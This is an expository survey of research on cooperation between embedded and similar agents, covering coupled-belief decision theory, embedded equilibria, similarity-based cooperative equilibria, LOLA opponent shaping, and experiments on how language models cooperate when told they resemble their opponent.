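If all the universes are deterministic, taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent would have done something else. The agent picks the action for which the remaining universes are best on average. It therefore acts as if it were choosing which universe it lives in, although its action is already fixed.

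### Functional similarity

An agent's policy can carry information about its environment when the environment contains similar agents. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, two animals may share genes, or two designers may independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity and measure it for a universe with policy π and environment ν as

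S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

The numerator is the prior probability of the policy and environment occurring together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is the number of bits that learning one would reveal about the other.

Suppose an agent thinks it either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. It also thinks the other player is a copy with probability 0.2, and otherwise has one of the same two policies at random. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to both players being cooperators, compared with 0.25 if the players were unrelated. The similarity of that universe is log₂(0.3/0.25), or about 0.26 bits. The similarity of a universe with one cooperator and one defector is about −0.32 bits. The average over all four combinations,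 weighted by their probabilities, is about 0.03 bits. It would be 1 bit if the agent were certain that the other player was a copy.

Beliefs are decoupled if w(π, ν) = w(π) · w(ν) for every pair, and coupled otherwise. With decoupled beliefs, the agent's action tells it nothing about the environment:

w(ν | a) = w(ν) · Σ w(π)·π(a) / Σ w(π)·π(a) = w(ν)

The sums run over all policies and cancel. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the same holds after any history, so an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs, such as Self-AIXI, chooses exactly as a dualist agent does. Describing the agent as part of the world therefore changes its behaviour only if its prior also links its policy to the rest of the world.

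Coupled beliefs can also improve predictions. In a universe with positive similarity S, the upper limit on the agent's total prediction error is S bits lower than with decoupled beliefs, and where S is negative, the limit is higher. These are only limits, and some coupled priors give exactly the same predictions as their decoupled versions. The team also proves that coupled beliefs predict at least as well on average, but the average uses the agent's own prior, so the result gives little assurance for an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

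### Two copies that find out they are alike

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. They set the discount factor to zero, so each agent cares only about the current round. It has no reason to reward or punish the other's earlier moves and uses past rounds only as evidence.

Each agent assigns prior weights to a large set of deterministic policies. It believes with probability α that the other player is an exact copy of itself, and with probability 1 − α that the other player's policy is a separate random draw from the same set. The two agents are in fact copies, so they make the same move in every round.

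Let m be the prior probability that one randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves so far. While both agents defect, this is the probability that it would have defected throughout. The two hypotheses then have these weights:

The other is a copy: α · m

The other is independent: (1 − α) · m · m

The first line has a single m because one draw accounts for both players' moves. The second has two because both draws must produce the same moves separately. Dividing through by m gives the probability c that the other player is a copy:

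c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Cooperating earns one point more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and one point less if it is independent. The agent therefore cooperates when c is above one half, which is equivalent to

α > m / (1 + m)

Before the first round, m is 1, so α must exceed one half, the same threshold as for a functional reasoner in a single game against a twin. But m can fall in later rounds, and the threshold falls with it.

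Suppose that α is 0.2, that 10% of policies by weight defect for ever against a defector, and that in each round half of the remaining policies that have defected so far switch to cooperation:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Threshold for α | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Defect |
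| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.18 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

Both agents defect in the first three rounds. This shared record leads them to cooperate in the fourth, because m is now below 0.25 and the threshold is therefore below 0.2. They keep cooperating because m can only stay the same or fall as the history gets longer. Each agent gets 1 in each of the first three rounds and 2 in every later round.

Suppose that 30% of policies defect for ever, instead of 10%. Then m never falls below 0.3, and the threshold never falls below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Since α is 0.2, which is below the threshold, the agents defect for ever. A longer record stops helping, because two independent programs that always defect would produce the same record as two copies. The agents fail to cooperate because they think permanent defectors are common, even though neither agent is one.

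The evidence can also mislead an agent. If the agent in the table met a program that always defects, it would see three matching moves and cooperate in the fourth round, getting 0 while the defector got 3. Two deterministic copies can't make different moves after a matching history, so the agent would then drop the copy hypothesis and defect from then on. Unlike FairBot, the agent can therefore be exploited, though a permanent defector can do so only once.

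The example covers only exact copies and independent players. A player whose program differed from the agent's in one rare situation would count as a copy until that situation arose, and as an independent player afterwards. The general theory covers partial similarity, but this calculation doesn't show how much similarity cooperation requires.

### Embedded equilibria

The cooperation the two agents settle into is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because each could gain a point by defecting if the other's policy stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new equilibria that build on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which a player's beliefs about the others may vary with its own move.

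In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and its observations never contradict those beliefs. Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma assigns probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. Each then expects the other's move to match its own, as an evidential reasoner facing a twin would, and so cooperates. The same reasoning holds as the probability of both cooperating approaches 1. In the limit, each player is certain that both will cooperate but still believes that if it had defected, the other would have too. Both do cooperate, so neither observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

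This definition does not require the belief about defecting to be true. Two players with unrelated programs could both hold it, cooperate forever, and never find out that it is false.

The embedded equilibrium is stricter. All the players share one model of how their policies depend on each other, which might come from known kinship or from a designer who trained them together. Each player uses the true probabilities for actions it takes and the shared model for actions it never takes. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the players are twins in that model, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium if they are independent.

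A correlated equilibrium also links the players' moves, but through a device, such as a traffic light, that sends each player a private message. No player gains by ignoring its own message. A driver who considers running a red light assumes that the drivers with a green light will still go.

| Type of equilibrium | What a player assumes about the others when it considers a different move | Can both cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma? |
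|---|---|---|
| Nash | Their policies stay fixed | No |
| Correlated | They still follow their own messages | No |
| Subjective embedded | They may change, according to the player's own beliefs | Yes |
| Embedded | They may change, according to a shared model | Yes, if the model links them |

Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does. In the classical theory, by contrast, every subjective equilibrium of a repeated game leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

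### When agents reach an equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues prove a version of Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem for embedded agents playing the same repeated games. The theorem assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, and that each agent plays an embedded best response. Then, for any small ε, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' play eventually comes within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium and stays there. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs are decoupled, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in the original theorem.

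The grain of truth condition is harder to meet here because the true universe includes the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets the condition because "defect for three rounds and then cooperate" is one of the policies the agents consider.

The agents with α = 0.2 that defect forever also converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, as the theorem requires, so convergence doesn't imply cooperation.

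Its guarantee becomes much weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn the value of their actions. The team proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The two matching-pennies players were stuck in such an equilibrium because they never tested their pessimistic beliefs about changing their routines. Coupled beliefs can also keep an embedded agent stuck, because it may take deviating from its policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if the deviation itself would do no harm.

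Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can also get stuck. Meulemans and colleagues construct a simplicity prior and a computable environment in which such an agent never reaches its best response, even though it has a grain of truth. Their proof also covers Self-AIXI and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the second assumption behind the Self-AIXI convergence result holds in all but a few exotic cases. Agents can avoid the problem by planning further ahead as time passes. Thompson sampling might help agents escape false beliefs about actions they never take, but nobody has yet adapted it to coupled beliefs, and random exploration can be dangerous.

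### Why simple universes contain similar agents

Cooperation in the repeated game depends on α being high, which Meulemans and colleagues justify by appealing to Occam's razor. Describing a universe with two different agents takes two programs, while describing one with two copies of the same agent takes one program and an instruction to run it twice. If each program is 100 bits long, the first description takes about 200 bits and the second only slightly more than 100. Under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, the two copies get far more weight than any particular pair of different programs.

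The advantage is much smaller over all the different programs combined. Suppose the instruction "run the same program again" takes three bits, which gives the copy hypothesis a relative weight of 1/8. The separate programs, each weighted by its length, can have a total weight of as much as 1. If they do, α is about 1/9, or 0.11. In the repeated game above, this is enough for cooperation if 10% of policies defect forever, since the threshold eventually falls to about 0.09, but not if 30% do. "Always defect" is a very short program, so a simplicity prior also gives it substantial weight. Occam's razor is therefore a good reason to expect α to be above zero, but a weaker reason to expect it to be high enough for cooperation.

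The team's theorem on coupling shows that a simplicity prior always links policies with environments, whichever programming language is used to measure length. For any number of bits, some policy and environment have a functional similarity above that number. The proof builds both from the same long piece of code. If the policy and the environment each take about 1,000 bits to describe, and describing both together also takes about 1,000, their similarity is about 1,000 bits. A further theorem extends this to programs that differ in structure but share subroutines, as long as an observer could work out what those subroutines do from the programs' behaviour. Neither theorem gives a value for α in an actual game.

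### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorem applies to a broad range of universes only if each agent has hypotheses that include the other agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such hypotheses for embedded agents as well as dualist ones. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

The inductor is a weighted average ρ of the predictions of many programs. These programs can consult an oracle that answers questions such as "After history h, does ρ give the next bit a probability above p of being 1?" The oracle's answers affect the programs' predictions and therefore ρ, which determines the correct answers. As with a reflective oracle, the answer can be random when the probability is exactly p. The team proves that a consistent set of answers exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one such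 set.

A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs, and someone has to build a predictor on top of it. The inductor answers questions about the agent's own predictor directly. When programs run forever, it also leaves the missing probability out of its predictions instead of dividing it among the possible outputs.

The inductor also has two limitations. All agents that use it must share one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Each program can also make only a limited number of queries before each output, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. The team therefore uses agents that plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes, and proves that these agents also approach an equilibrium.

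Meulemans and colleagues compare the inductor to a neural network that has learned from records of agents predicting each other. The network immediately predicts an agent's next action, without simulating an agent that simulates another agent. Wyeth, who took no part in the work, considered it a substantial advance in the theory of embedded agency and placed the inductor about halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction.

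### Rewriting the agent as a dualist

Any embedded agent that plays its best response can be turned into a dualist one. Its predictions ρ(e | h, a) define an environment, and a dualist agent that is certain it is in that environment calculates the same values and can follow the same policy.

Meulemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and work it out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their dualist agent gives probability α to an environment in which the other player's move always copies its own move in the same round, and the rest to opponents with independent policies. After a run of mutual defection, the copying environment has weight α and the independent opponents have weight (1 − α) · m. The threshold is the same as before, so the dualist agent cooperates in the same rounds.

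They concede that the difference is mainly philosophical for agents that simply play a best response. Their first reply is that the dualist cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the other player's. The players actually move at the same time, and neither affects the other. In a repeated game where the agent knows this, it has to exclude the copying environment, and then only an embedded agent can cooperate for this reason. The distinction also remains in the definitions of equilibrium, since mutual cooperation in a single round is never a Nash equilibrium.

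The second reply is that dualist and embedded agents would explore differently under Thompson sampling. A dualist agent that is certain of its environment has nothing left to learn, while an embedded agent is still unsure which universe it is in.

They also argue that Occam's razor supports a high α for a universe with two copies, but not for a specially invented copying environment. This reply is weaker because "return the player's own move" is a very short program, so AIXI's prior would give it considerable weight too. The copying environment works less well when the two copies see different things, such as when one sees a red light and the other a green one. To predict the second copy, a dualist then needs a hypothesis that contains the agent's whole policy, whereas an embedded agent can use the policy already in its universe.

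### Evidence or effect

Coupled beliefs don't lead to cooperation unless the agent also reasons evidentially. After three rounds, the agent in the table gives a 54% probability to the other player being a copy. A causal reasoner with the same prior and evidence updates its beliefs on percepts but not on the action it is considering, so defecting still looks one point better, and it defects forever.

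Meulemans and colleagues consider causal decision theory correct for an agent that is outside the system it models. An embedded agent's decision is an event inside the universe, so in their view it isn't an intervention from outside, and the agent predicts worse if it ignores the evidence its action provides. But Lewis would have accepted the prediction and still defected, so better predictions don't settle the dispute about how to choose.

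The team also presents its theory as a way to get the same cooperation as functional decision theory without supposing anything impossible. The agent is unsure which program it is running, and asks what to expect if that program turns out to be one that cooperates, rather than what would happen if its program had a different output. Schwarz proposed a similar fix.

The two theories still disagree in other cases. The embedded agent takes account of what it has already seen, so it would normally pay a blackmailer who has made a demand, whereas a functional agent might refuse. If the embedded agent's prior links petting the kitten with the parasite, it does not pet the kitten, as with Everitt and colleagues' evidential planners.

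### From ideal agents to trained networks

Like AIXI, the ideal agent is uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical version, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how quickly the benefits would then disappear. Their proofs also assume that every agent has the same oracle, which they describe as a "precomputed consistency" that separately built systems wouldn't have.

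Three months later, members of the same group tested a more practical approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). They trained small sequence models, networks that process a whole history and predict what comes next, on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half of its games against another learning model and half against simple programs with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The models had to infer which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

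One of the two training methods takes its inspiration from the theory of embedded agents. A single network p predicts actions, observations and rewards together. The agent estimates the value Q of each possible action by letting the network imagine how the game would continue, and then shifts the network's own prediction towards the better actions:

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β · Q(h, a))

The setting β determines how much the values count. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games so that it learns to predict the improved behaviour, and they repeat the process. The other method was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no such model.

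With both methods, the learning models came to cooperate with each other. Both ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game who their opponent was, or trained them only against another learning model.

The researchers traced the cooperation in three steps. First, a model trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned extortion, meaning it steered its adaptable opponent into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the points. Finally, they trained two extorting models against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, through further training, across games.

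This is a different route to cooperation from the one in the theory. The two models influence each other through their moves over 100 rounds, so the actions-only assumption still holds, and a dualist account can explain the result. Recognising each other as alike doesn't seem to be why the models cooperated, since they defected when they knew their opponent was another learner. The experiment supports the value of predicting other agents, but it doesn't test whether a trained network would cooperate because it treats its own choice as evidence about a similar network's choice.

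## Networks and language models that know how alike they are

The models that Weis and colleagues trained had to infer what kind of player they faced from its moves. A program that can read its opponent's source code can learn this before the first move. But developers seldom reveal all their code, and a neural network's weights are hard to interpret even for someone who has them. In some games, agents can cooperate knowing only a single number that measures how alike they are.

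### A score instead of source code

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors study a game in which each player submits a policy that sees only a difference score. The score is low when the two policies are alike. A trusted mediator could supply it, or the agents could notice that they came from the same code base. The actions-only assumption fails because the score depends on both policies, even though neither policy reads the other.

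The simplest policy of this kind cooperates if the score is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. Suppose the score is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The first player cooperates 25% of the time, when its noise is at most 0.25, and the second cooperates 50% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first averages 1.75 and the second averages 1. The second would average 1.5 if it lowered its threshold to 0.5, because both would then cooperate half the time.

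If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both players always cooperate. The table shows what happens if only the first player changes its threshold. With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In the last column, it raises the other player's by 3.

| First player's threshold | First cooperates | Second cooperates | First player's payoff (benefit 2) | First player's payoff (benefit 3) |
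|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If the first player lowers its threshold by 0.1, its own cooperation falls by 20 percentage points, because the score also rises by 0.1. The second player sees only the higher score, so its cooperation falls by 10 points. Cheating therefore doesn't benefit the first player if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost. With the usual payoffs, the benefit is exactly twice the cost, so cheating makes no difference to the first player's payoff until its threshold drops below 0.5, after which it loses. With a benefit of 3, any change to its threshold makes it worse off.

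Any equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, as are thresholds so low that both players always defect. The equilibria also depend on the shape of the noise. With the usual payoffs and bell-shaped noise, the players are in equilibrium only if their thresholds are equal and no higher than the most likely value of the noise. Each then cooperates at most half the time and gets at most 1.5 on average.

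With a suitably designed score, players can sustain the same outcomes as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem for readable programs, including those in which one player cooperates more than the other. The score needs only two values, one for an opponent that submitted the agreed policy and one for every other opponent.

Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that more natural scores rule out such deals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The score must be symmetric between the players and lowest for exact copies, and a player must be able to make any move while looking as different as possible from the other. The best equilibria then give both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

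### Training networks to use the score

To test whether neural networks could learn such policies, the same researchers used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each move is a function from inputs to outputs. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, but players can also choose functions between these two or entirely different ones. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The difference score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise.

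The networks took turns training, each improving its payoff against the other's current policy. When they started from random settings, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is a best response to itself. But a network does best by defecting against an opponent that ignores the score, so neither network gains by starting to use it.

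The researchers solved this with pretraining. Each network first trained separately against exact copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, the networks learned to cooperate at low scores and to move towards defection as the score rose. The two networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

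The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly became less cooperative when they began training against each other. The experiment therefore shows that some cooperation learned in pretraining can survive self-interested training. Practising against random networks may also leave a network unprepared for an opponent that has learned to defect while looking fairly similar to it.

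### Learning that looks ahead to the other's learning

An older method lets self-interested learners discover cooperation without such practice by giving them access to each other's parameters, the numbers that determine a policy's behaviour. Foerster, Chen and colleagues called it LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters as if the other player's were fixed, whereas a LOLA learner works out how the other player's next training step would change that player's parameters and how its own parameters would influence that step.

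Let x be the learner's parameters and y the other player's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The two learners move x in these directions:

Ordinary: ∂V₁/∂x

LOLA: ∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

In the extra term, ∂²V₂/∂x∂y measures how x changes the direction in which the other player learns, and ∂V₁/∂y measures how that movement affects the learner's value. η is the assumed size of the other player's step. The learner only has to calculate derivatives with the parameters, not interpret them.

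The ultimatum game shows how the extra term works. A proposer splits $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and leaving $2. The responder always accepts a fair offer but can reject an unfair one, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the proposer is fair half of the time and the responder accepts half of the unfair offers. An ordinary responder's derivative is 1, so it learns to accept unfair offers more often, since $2 is better than nothing. For a LOLA responder with η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 4 × (−8) = −3.2, making the total −2.2. It learns to reject unfair offers more often because this teaches the proposer to be fair.

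Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 3 subtracted from each of the usual payoffs. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, like the simple programs that Weis and colleagues later used. Over 50 training runs, LOLA learners played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and ordinary learners in 20.8%. With the 3 added back, LOLA learners averaged 1.94 per round and ordinary learners averaged 1.02, close to the payoff from permanent defection.

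They also tried the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour, but this share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its moves. Moves alone can't reveal the exact parameters, because many settings of a network produce the same behaviour. For example, one can swap a network's internal units without changing its output.

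LOLA can also make both players worse off. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) illustrates this with the tandem game, in which players choose numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each player wants its own number to be large and the other's to be small. Ordinary learners settle where x + y = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. LOLA learners choose higher numbers because each expects the other to lower its number in response. At η = 0.1 they settle near x + y = 1.31, with a combined payoff of about −0.82. The paper's method, SOS, weakens the extra term when it would cause this. According to *LOQA* (2024), a later method called COLA addressed another flaw in LOLA, whose learners each treat the other as an ordinary learner even when both use LOLA.

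### Transparent opponents in a single round

The repeated game allows tit-for-tat, so LOLA's success there doesn't show that transparency helps in a single round. Adrian Hutter (not Marcus Hutter, who developed AIXI) tested whether it does in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020). His agents play one round at a time, can predict each other's move, and learn after each round. An agent's policy consists of four adjustable probabilities: that it simulates its opponent, and that it cooperates when it hasn't simulated, when the simulated opponent cooperates, and when the simulated opponent defects. The probability of simulating is capped at 99.9% so that the agents don't simulate each other forever. One possible policy is the grounded FairBot, which nearly always simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

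Ordinary learners always ended up defecting. Two LOLA learners almost always cooperated when each assumed the other's learning steps were about three times their actual size. Even when they assumed the correct step size, they averaged about 29 points in a game where mutual cooperation scored 30 and mutual defection scored 10.

Hutter also started ordinary learners close to the grounded FairBot, and their cooperation broke down after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, the best reply is to cooperate unconditionally, so each agent simulates the other less, which gives the other less reason to cooperate. LOLA learners avoided this because they accounted for the fact that being too trusting would teach the other to defect.

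The same method did worse in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A LOLA learner that assumed larger steps could force its opponent to swerve. When both learners assumed large steps and used the original, approximate form of LOLA, they often both drove straight and crashed.

Later methods avoid LOLA's assumptions about how the other player learns. One group treats several of the opponent's training steps as part of a single long game, so the learner needs no derivatives of those steps, but one player must still learn quickly and the other slowly. Weis and colleagues removed that requirement by using sequence models that adapt to an opponent within each game, as the fast learner did, while training changes their weights slowly across games. Language models also adapt to what they read, so researchers can test the effect of similarity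 by describing the opponent in a prompt.

### Telling language models that they are alike

Without such a description, cooperation is rare in single games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested a wider set of 38 games and measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between generations of Google's.

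In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They labelled the moves A0 and A1 and told each model to maximise its own points. They then told it that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", with X between 0 and 100, and defined this as how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem. They added that each agent was independently maximising its own points and that the other agent saw the same message. They collected ten answers from each model at every score.

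An earlier prompt, "you are X% similar to your opponent", was too vague. Some models interpreted it as shared style or values, some as a correlation between answers, and others as the probability that both agents drew their answers from the same distribution.

With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores had very different effects:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
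|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from never to always |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score and rises slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The written reasoning shows two ways of turning a score into a decision. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed a 40% chance that the other player would copy its choice and a 60% chance that the other player would defect regardless. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 and defecting 1, so Qwen defected. On this reading, cooperating is worth more than defecting when the score is above 50%. At 80%, Claude Haiku treated the score as the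 chance that the two moves would match, whichever move it made. It calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. On this second reading, cooperating is worth more when the score is above 75%, the same threshold as for an evidential reasoner facing a similar player.

Kundu and colleagues base an equilibrium concept on the first reading. A strategy that all players share is stable if no player gains by switching, given that each of the others makes the same switch with probability b. This condition is the same as Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and the players are exact copies when b is 1. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome when b is above one half, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below one half.

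Other models drew the opposite conclusion from a high score. At 100%, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku both gave Lewis's argument for defecting against a twin: defecting is better whatever the other player does, the other player would reason the same way, and so both would defect.

### Shared reasoning or friendly wording?

A model might cooperate because it works out what a similar player would do, or because the word "similar" sounds friendly. Changing the payoffs is one way to separate these explanations. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at much lower similarity scores, and cooperated almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the predicted threshold unchanged, had no clear effect. A friendly word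 wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, although a larger benefit could also make cooperation more attractive for other reasons. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's gradual rise in cooperation became a sharp switch, as predicted.

The written reasoning supports the same explanation. Another model checked it for 17 kinds of justification and found appeals to the player's own payoff throughout. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. But a model's written reasoning may not determine its move.

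The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. Kundu and colleagues restated every similarity score as a difference, so "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. In another test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

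The researchers also told models where the score came from. The sources included questions about Newcomb-like problems, a personality test, a survey of career interests, and coin tosses and die rolls by an outside process unrelated to either agent. The source made little difference for most models. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated scores from coins and dice as noise, and at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The researchers compare this to people being more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

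This control is weaker than it looks because the prompt still included the claim that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar. A model that accepted the claim had a reason to cooperate, even if it recognized that coin tosses couldn't support the claim. The prompt also included an instruction to think hard about how important the source was, which gave models some reason to doubt the claim.

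Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, more directly separated the effect of matching choices from that of shared identity. Across more than 200,000 decisions, the seven models they studied cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a matching copy of themselves. If loyalty to their own kind explained this cooperation, they should have cooperated more with the copy. The result supports the explanation that models reason about matching choices, at least when the prompt makes the match clear.

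Both explanations can apply to the same model. Gemini responded to payoffs much as the theory predicts and kept cooperating when the word "similar" was removed, so it seems to have reasoned from the score. But it accepted scores from coin tosses, so it didn't check whether the score was good evidence.

The models' reasoning also showed limits when a third player was added. In a public goods game, each of three players could keep one unit or contribute it, and each contribution gave the group 1.5 units to share. A contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution and another half from each other player who follows it, so the theory again gives a threshold of 50%. But DeepSeek never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%, and Claude Haiku never contributed. Kundu and colleagues suggest that models may focus on the chance that both other players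 cooperate, which is only 25% when each follows with probability 50%. Doing so overstates the risk, because one other player's contribution helps even if the third keeps its unit.

### Scores from actual behaviour

Kundu and colleagues also replaced the invented scores with measured ones. They gave five of the models 150 questions from each of four tests and compared their answers, then told each pair its score and had the models play. With these payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the average rate of cooperation. The models averaged 1.73, or 73% cooperation, with scores from moral dilemmas and 1.71 with scores from a personality test. They averaged only 1.43 with scores from Newcomb-like questions, which are closer to the decision at hand. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models agreed so rarely that they almost always defected and averaged 1.02.

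When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores on all four tests. The average payoff for Humanity's Last Exam rose to 1.62, although the models' answers were no more alike than before.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, let agents infer similarity from past play. Their agents, built on large pretrained models, settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The researchers explain this cooperation with their theory of embedded agents. Some agents saw their whole history with a partner, while others saw how both had played against the same preset opponents. An agent can also use such records to predict its partner's next move directly, without inferring similarity. To rule this out, Kundu and colleagues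 showed their models only the final score.

Two models can have a high similarity score and still differ in whether they cooperate. Except on Humanity's Last Exam, all five models had similarity scores of at least 62% with one another. But one of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every similarity score, so a model that cooperates with it because the two are similar gets a payoff of 0.

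## Language models that write programs for each other to read

A reader can predict a player's move better from its source code than from a similarity score, provided the reader can work out what the code will do. Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now run program games that they previously studied mostly through theorems and short hand-written programs.

### Two tournaments between people

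In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Every program played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others and had ten seconds to choose a move. A program that ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

The top three of the 21 programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time, and the other two half of the time. Luck affected the scores a lot, since three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the program with the highest average score was one that cooperated with the three identical programs and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. Its author added the wait so that an opponent that simulated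 the program twice would run out of time.

As in the tournament that Oesterheld recalled, at least one entrant searched its opponents' code for telltale words. It found the word "quine" in the code of an opponent that defected in every game, and so cooperated with it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) sees the tournament as evidence that program analysis was fragile.

A second tournament, in 2014, used 100-round games and gave programs a built-in way to simulate each other. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs shared first place. All three used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish defection, and they cooperated with one another throughout the final.

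### Predicting what code will do

A language model can analyse code that the model's developers never anticipated. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this ability with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public research library. The model reads a program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the correct answer.

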